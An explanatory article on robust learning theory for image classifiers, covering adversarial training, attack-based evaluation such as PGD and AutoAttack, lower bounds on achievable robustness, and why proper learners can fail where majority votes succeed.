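# Whether robust learning theory explains the behaviour of practical deep networks

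## What robust learning theory says and what adversarially trained networks do

Statistical learning theory studies when a rule inferred from examples will also hold on new examples. Robust learning theory is the part of this field that adds an opponent, who may alter each new example slightly before it reaches the classifier. Most of the interest comes from image recognition, where researchers have known since about 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make an accurate neural network mislabel a picture. They call the altered picture an adversarial example.

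Theorists have proved results about how many examples a robust classifier needs and how large it must be. Practitioners train networks on attacked images and count how many attacked test images the networks still label correctly. These networks tend to label almost all of the attacked training images correctly but mislabel about half of the attacked test images. Researchers disagree about how much of this the theorems explain, and stating the question precisely requires some definitions.

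### The perturbation set and the robust risk

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a computer stores the image as 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. In CIFAR-10 research, an attacker is usually allowed to change each number by at most 8, up or down. When the numbers are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this limit, called epsilon, is 8/255, or about 3% of the range. The limit applies in the maximum norm, which measures only the largest single change, so the attacker may alter all 3,072 numbers at once.

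The perturbation set of the ship photograph, also called the threat model, contains every image the attacker can change it into. If none of the stored numbers is close to 0 or 255, the set holds 17 to the power 3,072 different images, a number with 3,780 digits. That is too many to check one by one, which causes much of the difficulty in measuring robustness.

The robust risk of a classifier is the probability that it errs on at least one point in the perturbation set of a random input. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, write it as

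$$R_{\mathcal U}(h;\mathcal D)=\mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\sup_{z\in\mathcal U(x)}\mathbf 1[h(z)\neq y]\Big].$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $(x,y)$ is an image and its correct label drawn at random from the distribution $\mathcal D$, and $\mathcal U(x)$ is the perturbation set of $x$. The expression in brackets equals 1 if $h$ mislabels any image $z$ in $\mathcal U(x)$ and 0 otherwise. The ship therefore counts as a full error if even one of its $17^{3072}$ perturbed images is mislabelled. If the attacker cannot change the image, $\mathcal U(x)$ contains only $x$ and the formula gives the ordinary error rate.

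Nobody knows $\mathcal D$ either. What a training algorithm can work with is the robust empirical risk, the same quantity averaged over the $m$ training examples:

$$\hat R_{\mathcal U}(h;S)=\frac1m\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ \sup_{z\in\mathcal U(x)}\mathbf 1[h(z)\neq y].$$

The robust generalization gap is the robust error on test data minus the robust error on training data. A network that misclassifies 2% of attacked training images and 53% of attacked test images has a gap of 51 percentage points.

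### Adversarial training and the attacks that measure it

The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training: at each step, alter the training images so as to raise the network's current loss, then train on the altered images. (The loss is a smooth stand-in for error, large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this as one problem nested inside another:

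$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximization searches for the allowed change $\delta$ that increases the loss most, as an attacker would. The outer minimization searches for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even under that change.

For the inner problem nearly everyone uses projected gradient descent, or PGD. On the ship photograph it runs as follows.

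1. Add a random change of at most 8 to each of the 3,072 numbers.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, with the weights held fixed. For each number the sign of the gradient shows whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every number by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any number that has strayed more than 8 from its original value. This is the projection.
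5. Repeat steps 2 to 4. Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds in their CIFAR-10 training.

One round of the attack is $x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\big(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\big)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ the projection. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered ship image, as it would with an ordinary image. The next time the algorithm trains on the ship image, the weights have changed and the attack starts from another random point.

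PGD finds a nearby local maximum of the loss, but not necessarily the highest one. Mądry and colleagues examined this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The maxima it found were far apart, but their loss values were nearly equal, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD does about as well as any gradient-based attack, though Mądry and colleagues concede that an isolated higher maximum could still exist.

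The score still depends on the strength of the attack. Their CIFAR-10 network correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images, 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% when the attack ran for twenty steps. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack, is therefore only an upper estimate of one minus the robust risk, because a better attack may cause errors that the last one did not.

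For some years researchers chose and tuned their own attacks, and the robust accuracies they published were often too high. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) replaced this practice with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with nothing for the user to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls, and they differ in the loss they try to increase. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and tries random changes, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

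AutoAttack combines four different attacks because a single attack can overstate a network's robustness. When a network gives its chosen label a probability extremely close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic and PGD stops making progress. Dividing all the network's raw scores by a constant lets PGD work again without changing the network's decisions, so the apparent robustness came only from the scale of the scores. In Croce and Hein's tests, one CIFAR-10 network kept 79.67% accuracy against the attack built on the usual loss but 40.22% against all four. For the network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy under attack fell from the reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original publication for 48 of 49 networks without random components, and for 13 of them the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

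An AutoAttack score can be higher than a network's true robust accuracy. One of the networks, which classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, has a mathematical certificate that guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%. Its AutoAttack score is 93.96%, so the score is at most 0.64 percentage points too high. Most networks have no such certificate, so the size of their error is unknown. Even so, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool of RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers.

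### What learning theory measures

A theorem about learning needs to specify a hypothesis class, which is the learner's set of candidate functions. For a neural network of fixed design, each setting of the weights gives one function, and the class contains all of these functions. A much smaller class contains the rules "call it a fever if the temperature is at least $t$", with one rule for each value of $t$. A proper learner always outputs a member of the class, while an improper learner may output something else, such as a majority vote among several members.

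PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct", is a framework that Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A class is PAC learnable if, for any tolerated error rate and any level of confidence, some finite number of examples is enough *whatever the distribution of the data*. For the fever rules, suppose that a correct cut-off exists and that the learner uses the lowest temperature labelled "fever" in its sample. It errs only on temperatures between the true cut-off and its own. For the error rate to exceed 5%, all the examples must have missed a stretch that holds at least 5% of the probability. With 90 examples, the chance of this is at most 0.95 to the power 90, just under 1%. So 90 patients from any hospital are enough for 99% confidence that the error rate is at most 5%. Robust PAC learning uses the same definition but replaces the ordinary error rate with the robust risk.

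The VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced, is the largest number of points that a hypothesis class can label in every possible way. The fever rules can give a single temperature either label, but no cut-off calls 37 degrees a fever and 39 degrees healthy, so their VC dimension is 1. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3. In ordinary learning, a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to that dimension.

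Rademacher complexity depends on the actual sample, which makes it more flexible. Toss a coin for each training example, write down +1 or −1, and search the class for the function whose losses best match the tosses, with loss 1 on the +1 examples and loss 0 on the −1 examples. The complexity is the average of toss times loss under the best match. A class with a single function scores 0, because its hits and misses cancel over many rounds of tossing. A class that can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers scores 1/2, since about half the tosses come up +1 and it collects all of them. In the robust version each loss is the worst loss over the example's perturbation set. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, start from this bound, which holds for every function $f$ in the class at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

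$$\tilde R(f)\ \le\ \tilde R_n(f)+2\,\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the robust risk, measured by a loss between 0 and $C$. The right side is the sum of the robust empirical risk, twice the Rademacher complexity, and a term that accounts for unlucky sampling. The sampling term is only about 0.022 for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with a loss of at most 1 and a 1% chance of failure. Whether the bound is informative therefore depends mainly on the complexity. If the class can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers, the complexity is 1/2, so the middle term is 1 and the bound on the error rate is 1.02 even when the robust empirical risk is zero. A bound of 1 or more is vacuous because every classifier has an error rate of at most 1.

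The usual theoretical case for adversarial training rests on uniform convergence. As Montasser (2023) explains in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, this means that with enough data, any model in the class that has a small robust risk on the training set will also have a small robust risk on future examples. Such a guarantee is demanding because the bound has to hold for every function in the class at once, including the worst network, even if no training run would ever produce it.

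### The facts to explain

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) state the puzzle most clearly in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. They trained a wide residual network, a common design for image recognition, against PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. The network fit the attacked training images completely but reached only 47% accuracy on attacked test images. It scored about 87% on unaltered test images, so it had learned to recognise the classes. On MNIST, robust accuracy was around 90% and the training and test curves stayed close together. Later methods have narrowed the CIFAR-10 gap but not closed it. Xiao and colleagues give more recent robust accuracies of about 80% in training and 60% in testing.

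*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people correctly label roughly 90% of images attacked with AutoAttack.

Robust test accuracy also varies considerably with the training data, the size of the network and when training stops. The network at the top of Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 list had extra training data and scored 59.53%, fifteen points above the network of Mądry and colleagues, although the two networks differ in other ways, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the data. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving every image the same label, even though the same networks became accurate classifiers under ordinary training. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) measured a robust test error of 43.2% partway through a CIFAR-10 run and 51.4%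 at its end.

### Three tests for an explanation

A theorem can be correct and still explain none of this. Three tests help to tell what a given result contributes.

The simplest test of a bound is to compute it for a real network and a real dataset and see whether the result is informative. The network of Schmidt and colleagues has near-zero robust training error but 53% robust test error, so a correct bound on its robust risk cannot be much below 53%, and a bound of 100% or more is vacuous. Even a bound of 95% would be poor, because a classifier that answers "cat" to every image is wrong on 90% of CIFAR-10, and no attack can raise that error.

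A bound that fails the number test by a factor of a million can still be useful if it is larger for networks with larger gaps. The ranking test checks for this by computing the theoretical quantity for many trained networks and comparing the resulting order with the order of their measured gaps. Robust accuracy varies widely between networks, from 43.21% to 70.69% on CIFAR-10 among ten RobustBench models in *Auto-ART* (2026). Some quantities, such as the VC dimension, cannot rank networks within a hypothesis class because they have a single value for the whole class. The two networks of Rice and colleagues, one from partway through training and one from the end, share a design and a training set and belong to the same class, so the VC dimension cannot explain the eight-point difference between them.

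Ranking has its own weakness, since two quantities can rise together without one causing the other. Xiao and colleagues report that networks with larger weights have larger robust generalization gaps. Large weights may cause the gap, or both may grow as training goes on, in which case shrinking the weights would do little to reduce the gap. The forecast test is meant to separate such cases. Researchers change one factor, such as the amount of data, the network's size or the training time, keep the rest fixed, and check whether the theory predicted the result. The forecast should be one that could have failed. Almost any theory of learning implies that more data helps, so that prediction is weak support for a theory unless it also gives the right amount of improvement or the point where improvement stops. One forecast that failed came from the natural idea that robust test error rises late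 in training because the network is too large for its data. Rice and colleagues varied the size, and the late rise remained.

### Theorems about some distribution and claims about photographs

Before applying any of the tests, one has to check which distributions a theorem covers. A guarantee that holds for every distribution also holds for photographs, provided that training and test images are drawn independently from the same source, though it may be vacuous. An impossibility result usually states that for every learner there is some distribution on which that learner fails, which implies nothing about photographs.

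For any sample size, Montasser and colleagues construct a hypothesis class of VC dimension at most 1 on which every proper learner fails for some distribution. On that distribution, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, even though some member of the class has zero robust risk. The proof is sound and limits the guarantees that can be proved for proper learners in general. But the distribution is on points chosen to make that learner fail, and the proof gives no reason to think that pictures of ships and trucks are similar.

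Schmidt and colleagues studied a simple distribution, two bell-shaped clouds of points with one cloud for each class, and proved that every learner needs far more examples there for robust accuracy than for ordinary accuracy. They postulate that CIFAR-10 is hard for the same reason, and offer experiments on images as evidence. The proof alone can't establish this, because the difficulty of robust learning depends on the distribution. In their second distribution, every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Ordinary learning is as easy as with the clouds, but robust learning is much easier if the classifier first rounds each coordinate of its input to +1 or −1. MNIST resembles this second distribution because its pixels are mostly near black or near white, so Schmidt and colleagues used it to test the idea on real images. When they added a rounding step to an MNIST network, it needed far fewer training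 images to become robust.

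## How robust any classifier could be on real image data

Networks trained against attacks still mislabel about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 test images. This is a failure of learning only if some other classifier could do better. If most cat pictures differed from some dog picture by at most 16/255 in every pixel value, an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 could turn both pictures into the same image, halfway between them. Every classifier would then mislabel one of the two. Robust accuracy near 50% would be due to the images themselves, and a theory of learning would not need to explain it.

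Attempts to find such a limit start either from the mistakes that a classifier already makes or from the distance between the classes.

### Concentration of measure

If a classifier is wrong on 1% of images, those images form its error region. An attacker who can change an image by at most epsilon can fool the classifier exactly when part of the error region lies within epsilon of that image. The share of vulnerable images is therefore the probability of the error region after it is expanded to include every point within epsilon of it. In some high-dimensional spaces, even a small region covers almost everything after a slight expansion, a phenomenon called concentration of measure.

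A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, shows how strong the effect can be. A typical point lies about 55 units from the centre. Of all regions with a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat cut) gains the least probability when expanded to include every point within straight-line distance $\epsilon$. This expansion raises the half-space's probability from $\alpha$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\epsilon)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. For $\alpha=1\%$ and $\epsilon=5$ the result is $\Phi(-2.33+5)$, or 99.6%. So an attacker who can move each point 5 units, less than a tenth of its typical distance from the centre, can make any classifier with 1% error misclassify at least 99.6% of inputs.

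Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, work with a general form of this argument. For a data distribution $\mu$, the concentration function is

$$h(\mu,\alpha,\epsilon)=\inf_{\mathcal E}\{\mu(\mathcal E_\epsilon)\;:\;\mu(\mathcal E)\ge\alpha\},$$

where $\mathcal E_\epsilon$ is the region $\mathcal E$ thickened by $\epsilon$. A classifier with ordinary error $\alpha$ has a robust error of at least $h(\mu,\alpha,\epsilon)$. Here an altered image counts as an error if the classifier's label is wrong for the altered image itself, whereas the robust risk uses the label of the original. The definitions agree as long as changes within epsilon never alter what the picture shows.

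Gilmer and colleagues began this line of work in 2018 with data spread evenly over a sphere, and others extended it to the ball and the cube. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) summarises the results as showing that, however these spaces are divided into a few sizeable parts, most points are close to a part other than their own.

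Photographs are not spread evenly over the space of possible images, though. If you pick the 3,072 pixel values of a small colour image at random, you get coloured static. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) calls a distribution localized if nearly all of its probability sits in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. The assumptions behind the impossibility proofs fail for localized data, so the proofs don't settle whether a robust classifier for it exists. Checking whether real images are localized is generally intractable. The textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise presents the sphere theorem as a warning about geometry that probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

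### Measuring concentration on real images

Nobody can search every possible error region, but finding one that grows slowly is enough to show that the limit on robustness is at least as good as that region allows. Mahloujifar and colleagues looked for such regions among simple shapes. They took the CIFAR-10 images from the most crowded parts of the dataset, grouped them into clusters and drew a box around each cluster. The error region was everything outside the boxes. They adjusted the number of images inside the boxes until the error region held the desired share of the data, then measured how much it grew on test images.

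To compare this with a real network, they set the ordinary error close to the 12.7% of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. Their region held 14.2% of test images and grew to 29.2% at a budget of 8/255, while the network's robust error was 52.96%. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the region grew to 8.3%, while the network's robust error was 10.7%. Concentration might therefore account for most of the robust error on MNIST, but it leaves about 24 percentage points unexplained on CIFAR-10.

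Even these estimates were far too pessimistic. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with a single half-space. This makes the search much easier, because a thickened half-space is another half-space and a short formula gives the distance from any image to it. Their algorithm finds the directions in which the images vary most, tries each of them (and some distorted versions) as the direction of the cut, and places the cut so that the required share of images falls on the wrong side. They first tested it on a bell-shaped cloud in 784 dimensions, for which they could compute the right answer.

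| Data and budget (maximum norm) | Intended size of error region | Thickened region, boxes | Thickened region, half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped cloud, 1.0 | 5% | 89.75% | 26.37% (exact answer 25.95%) |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1% | 7.24% | 1.75% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 5% | 18.13% | 6.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 5% | 28.83% | 7.34% |

At the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10, a classifier with about 5% ordinary error could in principle have a robust error of only 6.3%. Prescott and colleagues measured this figure on 30,000 images that the search had not used. Its standard deviation over five random splits of the data was 0.13 points, so it should also hold for new images from the same source. They conclude that concentration is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets, and their results support this for the maximum norm.

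Fawzi and colleagues had earlier derived more pessimistic limits on robustness from the smoothness of networks that generate images. Prescott and colleagues object that these limits apply to the generated images, which may differ from real ones.

### Conflicts between classes as a matching problem

If a classifier makes no ordinary errors, its error region is empty and the concentration bound is zero, even if images of cats and dogs lie so close together that an attacker can make them identical. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) stresses that bounds based on the distance between classes, by contrast, apply even to a classifier that is perfect on unaltered images.

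Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to compute the lowest achievable robust error for two equally common classes. Two images of different classes conflict if the attacker can turn both into the same image. For distances like these, that is possible exactly when the images are at most twice the attacker's budget apart. The attacker can make any classifier get at least one image in each conflicting pair wrong.

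Four points on a line are enough to show how the method works. Cats are at 0 and 5, dogs are at 2 and 9, and all four points are equally likely.

- With a budget of 0.9, points conflict if they are at most 1.8 apart. None are, so a perfect robust classifier exists.
- With a budget of 1.5, the dog at 2 conflicts with both cats. The classifier can give up that dog and call everything below 7 a cat. It then errs on one point in four.
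- With a budget of 2, the cat at 5 also conflicts with the dog at 9. Now the attacker can pair off all four points, 0 with 2 and 5 with 9, and every classifier errs on at least half of them.

The bound depends on the largest set of conflicting pairs that share no point, called a maximum matching. At a budget of 1.5 there are two conflicts, but both involve the dog at 2, so the maximum matching contains only one pair. In a two-sided graph like this one, the König–Egerváry theorem guarantees that giving up one suitably chosen point from each matched pair resolves every conflict, so the bound is exact for the sample.

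Optimal transport extends the idea from finite samples to any two distributions. The problem is to rearrange one distribution into the other at the lowest average cost. Here, the cost of moving a cat onto a dog is 0 if the two conflict and 1 otherwise. If the lowest average cost is $C$, the lowest possible robust error is $\tfrac12(1-C)$. In the example with a budget of 1.5, one cat moves at cost 0 and the other at cost 1, so $C=\tfrac12$ and the error is $\tfrac14$.

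For real images, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training pictures from each of two classes, computed all four million distances between them, marked the conflicts and ran a standard matching algorithm. They used straight-line distance, known as the l2 norm, because in the maximum norm the classes were so far apart that the bounds were of little interest. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond an l2 budget of 1.5 on CIFAR-10, but kept working up to 3.8 on MNIST. Yet reducing the best possible classifier to guessing takes a much larger budget on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. If the distance between classes were the obstacle, one would expect training to break down first on MNIST, whose classes are closer together.

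Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2021) found in *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* that the optimal loss on CIFAR-10, with 5,000 images per class, stayed at zero up to an l2 budget of about 4.0. The usual CIFAR-10 attack changes each of an image's 3,072 pixel values by at most 8/255, so its l2 length is at most 1.74, well below that budget.

*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extended the calculation to more than two classes. Checking pairs of images for conflicts is then not enough, because an attacker may be able to turn a plane, a bird and a ship into the same image. A classifier that guesses among all three is right a third of the time, compared with half the time if the three overlap only in pairs. On the CIFAR-10 training set, though, conflicts among three or four images hardly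 affected the bound. At an l2 budget of 3, there were about three million conflicting sets of three images and ten million sets of four, and including them did not change the computed bound.

On CIFAR-10, the best classifiers with a mathematical robustness guarantee had a guaranteed robust accuracy of 40% at an l2 budget of 1.0 and 20% at a budget of 2.0. Dai and colleagues put the optimal robust accuracy at 100% for both budgets. The comparison somewhat favours the optimum, because they computed it on the training images and because a guaranteed figure may understate a network's true robust accuracy.

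Dai and colleagues made a fairer comparison in an experiment with 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. They used TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its prediction when an attacker changes the image. The network's error stayed near 0.6 at an attack budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero. Always answering "plane" would give an error of 0.67. Larger networks helped a little at small budgets and not at all at large ones. Dai and colleagues interpret this as a failure to fit the training data, which is a different problem from the robust generalization gap at 8/255 in the maximum norm.

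### How far apart the classes are

The simplest measurement is the distance between the two closest images with different labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) computes this distance in the maximum norm for four datasets. The datasets include SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which contains larger photographs from a subset of the ImageNet classes.

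| Dataset | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Twice the usual epsilon |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.062 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.062 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.01 |

An attacker can create a conflict only if the distance is at most twice epsilon, and none of the distances is that small. For CIFAR-10, 0.212 corresponds to 54 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, while two images that each move by 8 steps close a gap of only 16. Yang and colleagues had to remove a few bad examples. Three of the 73,257 images in SVHN were removed, including one that appeared twice with different labels, and Restricted ImageNet had three such duplicates and two other noisy images.

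They then proved that separation of this kind guarantees a robust classifier. Suppose any two images of different classes are at least $2r$ apart. For each class $i$, let

$$f(x)_i=\frac1r\,\mathrm{dist}\big(x,\mathcal X^{(i)}\big),$$

where $\mathcal X^{(i)}$ is the set of all images of that class, and pick the class with the smallest score. A ship is at distance 0 from the ships and, taking the CIFAR-10 figure, at least 54 steps from everything else. After an attack of 8 steps it is at most 8 from the ships and at least 46 from the rest, so the answer stays "ship". The argument works for any attack smaller than 27 steps. The scores also change slowly. When an image moves by some distance, its distance to a class changes by no more than that, so each score has a Lipschitz constant (the largest ratio of change in output to change in input) of at most $1/r$.

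Real networks only partly resemble this classifier. Yang and colleagues estimated how steeply each network's outputs changed around CIFAR-10 test images. The estimate was 426 for an ordinary network, which had no robust accuracy. It was 26 for an adversarially trained network, which had 43.5% robust accuracy, and 13 for the strongest version of TRADES, which had 48.6%.

However, the Lipschitz constant is an unreliable way to rank networks by robustness. A network trained with a gradient penalty had a constant of 28.5 and one trained with a light version of TRADES had 28.0, but their robust accuracies were 21.3% and 43.7%. This is partly because the constant depends on the scale of the outputs. Halving all of a network's outputs halves its constant without changing any of its decisions, so the constant means little without knowing how far apart the class scores are.

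### From a finite sample to all images

A sample without conflicts does not prove that the population has none. As an extreme example, suppose we draw 50,000 points from a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and label each by tossing a coin. The best possible classifier has an expected error of 50% on new points, with or without an attacker. But two random points lie about 78 apart, and even the closest pair in the sample will almost certainly be more than 70 apart, so the matching bound for this sample is zero for every l2 budget up to 35.

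Bhagoji and colleagues warned in 2021 that their bounds describe the sample and not the population. In tests on two overlapping Gaussian distributions, the bound computed from samples was too low, and the shortfall grew with the number of dimensions. On real images, their bound rose as they added more images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge a similar limitation, but argue that close pairs of different classes, if they exist, must be rare, because none turned up between the test and training sets. They also found that the real labels separate the images better than random labels do. This second check is stronger evidence, since a cloud of points labelled by coin toss would also pass the first.

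The same weakness affects Yang and colleagues' answer to an older argument. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a distribution on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. One feature gives the right label most of the time, and many others are each weakly correlated with the label. Combining the weak features allows near-perfect accuracy, but an attacker can reverse all their correlations at once with a small change. Yang and colleagues answer that this requires a perturbation at least as large as the gap between the two classes' averages on the weak features, whereas real image classes are much further apart than the perturbations usually allowed. But a finite sample from Tsipras and colleagues' distribution would also look well separated, because noise in the many weak features pushes individual points far apart. The measured distances alone therefore can't rule out that photographs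 contain similar features.

Working classifiers provide better evidence that CIFAR-10 is unlike the coin-toss cloud. The ordinary network of Yang and colleagues classified 93.8% of unaltered test images correctly, so the classes overlap very little before an attack. As noted earlier, people still label roughly 90% of images correctly after AutoAttack alters them. Those attacks were aimed at networks, and attacks aimed at people might succeed more often, so 90% is not a measured robust accuracy for human vision. Still, it makes a population optimum near 50% hard to believe. The half-space result also shows that a classifier's remaining ordinary errors need not make it vulnerable.

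### Whether a learner could find the robust classifier

Yang and colleagues trained a standard wide residual network on the CIFAR-10 test images themselves, and it reached 99.99% accuracy on them under a PGD attack. A network of ordinary size can therefore represent a robust classifier for those 10,000 images, but the result does not establish that it could do so for every image of the ten classes, or how to find such a network without the test images.

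The distance classifier has the same problem. It needs the distance to the set of *all* ships, but a learner has only 5,000 of them. If it uses the training images instead of the full classes, it becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives a new image the label of the closest training image. The table of distances shows that a new ship is at least 56 steps from every training image of another class, but not that any training ship is closer than that.

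Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that finding a classifier to match their error region might be infeasible, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether theirs can be learned, since building it requires the true labels. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also distinguishes between whether a robust classifier exists and whether we can learn one. It concludes that "we just struggle to learn robust classifiers that generalize well" and stresses the amount of training data.

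An experiment by Yang and colleagues illustrates how much the training method can affect robustness on the same images. They added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, to the strongest version of TRADES on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy on test images rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. The robust generalization gap fell from 42.7 to 26.5 percentage points, mostly because the network fit the training images less well, with robust accuracy on them dropping from about 91% to 79%.

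## Whether finite VC dimension guarantees robust learning

In ordinary learning, if a hypothesis class has finite VC dimension and the learner has enough data, any member that fits the training set will generalize, so the choice of training method matters little in principle. This is no longer true with an attacker. Montasser and colleagues showed that every proper learner fails on the classes of VC dimension 1 mentioned earlier. They also showed that every class of finite VC dimension has an improper learner that succeeds, whatever the perturbation set.

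Adversarial training is a proper learning rule because it outputs one set of weights for one network. The theorems therefore suggest a reason for the robust generalization gap. They also suggest a remedy, which is to train several networks and combine their predictions by vote.

### A class that defeats every proper learner

The first proof builds classifiers whose errors appear only on altered images. A small version uses six photographs of ships, far enough apart that their perturbation sets do not overlap. The class contains fifteen classifiers, one for each pair of photographs. Each classifier labels every image "ship" except for one altered version of each photograph in its pair, which it labels "not a ship". These altered images are different for every classifier. An attacker can therefore fool each classifier on the two photographs in its pair and on no others.

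Now suppose that only four of the six photographs ever occur, each equally often, and that the learner receives two random examples. The classifier whose exceptions lie near the two photographs that never occur is in the class and has zero robust risk, but the learner can't tell which two those are. It can only rule out classifiers with exceptions near its own examples. If the examples show different photographs, four photographs remain, two of which occur. Whatever pair the learner picks from these, on average one of the two occurs, so its robust risk averages 1/4. If both examples show the same photograph, the average is higher.

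The same argument works for any $m$, with $3m$ photographs, $m$ exceptions per classifier and $m$ training examples. Montasser and colleagues then combine the classes for every $m$ into one class, for which no number of examples is enough.

The VC dimension does not reflect the problem because it depends only on the labels of individual images. Two exceptions of the same classifier always get the same label, and exceptions of different classifiers never both get "not a ship". All other images are always labelled ships. No two images can therefore receive all four combinations of labels, so the VC dimension is 1. But if the class has one classifier for every subset of the six photographs, and not just for every pair, the attacker's successes can form any of 64 patterns, so the robust losses have VC dimension 6. The class still has VC dimension 1. With more photographs the gap can be arbitrarily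 large, and uniform convergence fails.

Every classifier in the construction labels the unaltered photographs correctly, and the one the learner chooses withstands every attack on its training examples but not every attack on new examples. Schmidt and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network showed roughly the same pattern. The resemblance is weak evidence that the construction explains the network's behaviour, because the construction's exceptions were designed to be unpredictable and nobody has shown that a network's weak spots are unpredictable too.

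Proper learners also succeed under fairly mild conditions. Each classifier has a set of inputs whose label an attacker can change. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that a proper robust learner exists if both the class of classifiers and the collection of these sets have finite VC dimension. It conjectures that most natural classes and perturbation types meet these conditions. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting class of neural networks has a gap between proper and improper learning.

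### Why a vote can succeed

In the ship example, a majority vote of any three different classifiers from the class solves the problem. No two of them share an exception, so at most one is wrong on any image, and the vote labels every image "ship", which no single classifier in the class does.

A classifier counts as wrong on a photograph if at least one altered version fools it. Five classifiers might therefore all count as wrong on the same photograph. If no altered version fools more than one of them, their majority vote is still right on every altered version.

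To turn this into a learner for any class of VC dimension $d$, Montasser and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Take every small subset of the training set, of a size proportional to $d$, and fit a classifier robustly to each.
2. List the altered versions of all training images, counting two versions as one if every classifier from step 1 is right or wrong on both alike. This makes the list finite even when the perturbation sets are infinite.
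3. Run boosting, which adds classifiers to a vote one at a time and gives more weight to items that earlier classifiers got wrong. Ordinary VC theory ensures that, for any weighting, some classifier from step 1 errs on less than a third of the weight. Boosting stops when at least 5/9 of the votes are correct on every item in the list.
4. Keep a random selection of the votes, large enough that the majority stays correct on every item.

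The few training examples used to fit the members of the final vote are enough to reconstruct it, so this is a *sample compression scheme*. The vote is also robustly correct on all the remaining training examples. Because there are limited ways to choose a few examples from many, a vote with a large robust risk is unlikely to be robustly correct on all the rest by luck.

The number of votes in step 4 depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$, which is the size of the largest set of classifiers in the class for which every possible combination of labels is produced by some input. The number of training examples the guarantee needs grows with $d\times d^*$, and $d^*$ can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. For $d=10$ that is 2,047, so the guarantee may need data in proportion to 20,470, compared with 10 for ordinary learning.

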